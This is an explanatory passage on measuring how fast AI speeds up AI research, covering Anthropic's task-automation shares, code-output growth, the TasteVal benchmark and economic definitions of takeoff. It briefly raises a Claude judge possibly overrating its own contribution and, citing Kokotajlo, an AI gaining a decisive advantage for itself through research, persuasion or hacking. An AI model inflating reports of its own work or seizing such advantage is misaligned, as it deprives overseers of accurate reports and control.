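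1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model assigned a level of automation.

By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

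The 26 per cent is a share of work, not an increase in speed. If those tasks made up 26 per cent of working time and Claude finished them instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, if the tasks Claude leads were not holding up other work.

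The measure also does not account for the quality of the work, and the judge is a version of Claude, the system under study. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the measured level will be too high. The rise since February is more reliable than the level if this bias stayed the same, but a newer Claude might judge differently from an older one.

### Lines of code

Code output has grown much faster than any estimate of research speed. In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as much code as before AI wrote much of it. In its October securities filing, the company put the figure for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

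Code is easy to count, but a longer program isn't necessarily better. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa considered what the eightfold increase implies. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day on code and four on everything else, such as choosing experiments and reading results. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of the other work, even instant coding only frees four more hours for that work, so the researcher can complete at most twice as many projects and produce at most twice as much code.

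An eightfold increase therefore means something else has changed. Researchers may be getting more research done by replacing their other work with code, for example by trying many versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to try. Kwa thought this had probably more than doubled their research output, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

The extra code may also be worth less. Kwa's note lists three possibilities:

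- AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing.
- Researchers may produce code more than 20 times as fast for minor jobs that they would once have skipped, with a value of only 5 to 20 per cent of normal code.
- They may write code that doesn't help their research, because working with AI is fun.

Kwa guessed that overall research progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's figure of 10 is much higher because it covers all progress, including the part that comes from growing computing power. Kwa leaves that part out, so software progress only has to double. By Cotra's square-root rule, that takes a fourfold increase in productivity, which is close to Kwa's guess.

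### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Choosing which experiments to run may limit progress more than writing the code does. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separately tests "experimental taste", the ability to design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

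The main result is a ratio of computing times. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Better research taste therefore counts the same as a faster chip, and the comparison doesn't require a measure of the model's intelligence.

GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

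Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's best solution on a scale where a very weak solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1. On this measure, however, the leading models' scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no significant change in pace.

Both trends can be true because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so a small difference in quality can correspond to a large difference in time. Suppose the expert scores 0.90 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that scores 1.00 after 10 hours has a multiplier of 4, but its score is only 0.10 higher than the expert's at 10 hours. The compute multiplier is the better guide if AI research is slowed by a lack of time on laboratories' chips, and the final scores are the better guide if it is slowed by the need for much better solutions.

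Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The multiplier used to double with every 15.7 points on the index and now doubles with every 4.6. This is rare direct evidence on the proportionality thesis, because it relates gains in general capability to gains in one of the skills that AI design requires. It suggests that a given gain in general capability now brings a larger gain in that skill. When they put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance of a runaway from improving research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the pace on their small problems carries over to the largest laboratories.

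There are reasons to doubt that. Every TasteVal problem has a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and its experiments run one at a time on a single chip, while laboratories run many at once on thousands of chips.

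The models mostly succeeded by combining or adjusting known methods. A model that classified 540 of the solutions found none with a wholly new component, but the human experts' solutions had none either. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

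An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a laboratory could afford about 30 model attempts for the price of one human attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn expect models would do better if they could spend as much as the humans did.

### Definitions by the effect on the world

Some writers define rapid improvement by its effects outside the laboratory. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He calls the arrival of powerful AI slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

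Both slow and fast takeoff would be dramatic. At 3 per cent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19 per cent annual growth, which the world economy has never achieved. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, because someone will probably build an AI that already has large effects before anyone builds a slightly better one that can transform the economy in a year.

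The test needs no measure of intelligence, only estimates of world output, which economists already make. Output has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that it has doubled. But the test describes how the economy responds to a series of machines and can't rank two of them. Output might surge because businesses adopt an old model, while the newest model has no effect because its developer uses it only internally.

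In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues used the pace of technology as the measure instead. They asked AI researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that global technological improvement would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years. The median answer was 20 per cent (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018).

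This comes closer to what people mean by a singularity, but "ten times faster" is ambiguous. It could mean ten times as many inventions a year, or productivity growth of 10 per cent instead of 1. Bloom and colleagues found that each percentage point of growth has taken a growing amount of research, so the two can differ greatly. Two researchers who gave the same answer may therefore have been predicting very different outcomes.

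In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, objected to economic tests such as growth in gross domestic product (GDP). He argued that the most important date is when people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come before economic growth speeds up. An AI that was very good at research, persuasion or hacking could give its owners, or itself, a decisive advantage while most of the economy carried on as usual.

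This is a strong objection to using economic output as a warning sign. Christiano argues that weaker systems will have visible effects before stronger ones arrive, but this assumes that companies sell the weaker systems and that customers have time to adopt them. If successive machines arrive within months and are used mainly to build the next, output may show very little effect until the process is far advanced.

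Measured output can also understate a large improvement, because it weights goods by their share of spending. Suppose AI makes software so cheap that people use a thousand times as much of it, while spending on software stays at 2 per cent of all spending. Measured output then rises by a factor of 1,000^0.02, or about 15 per cent.
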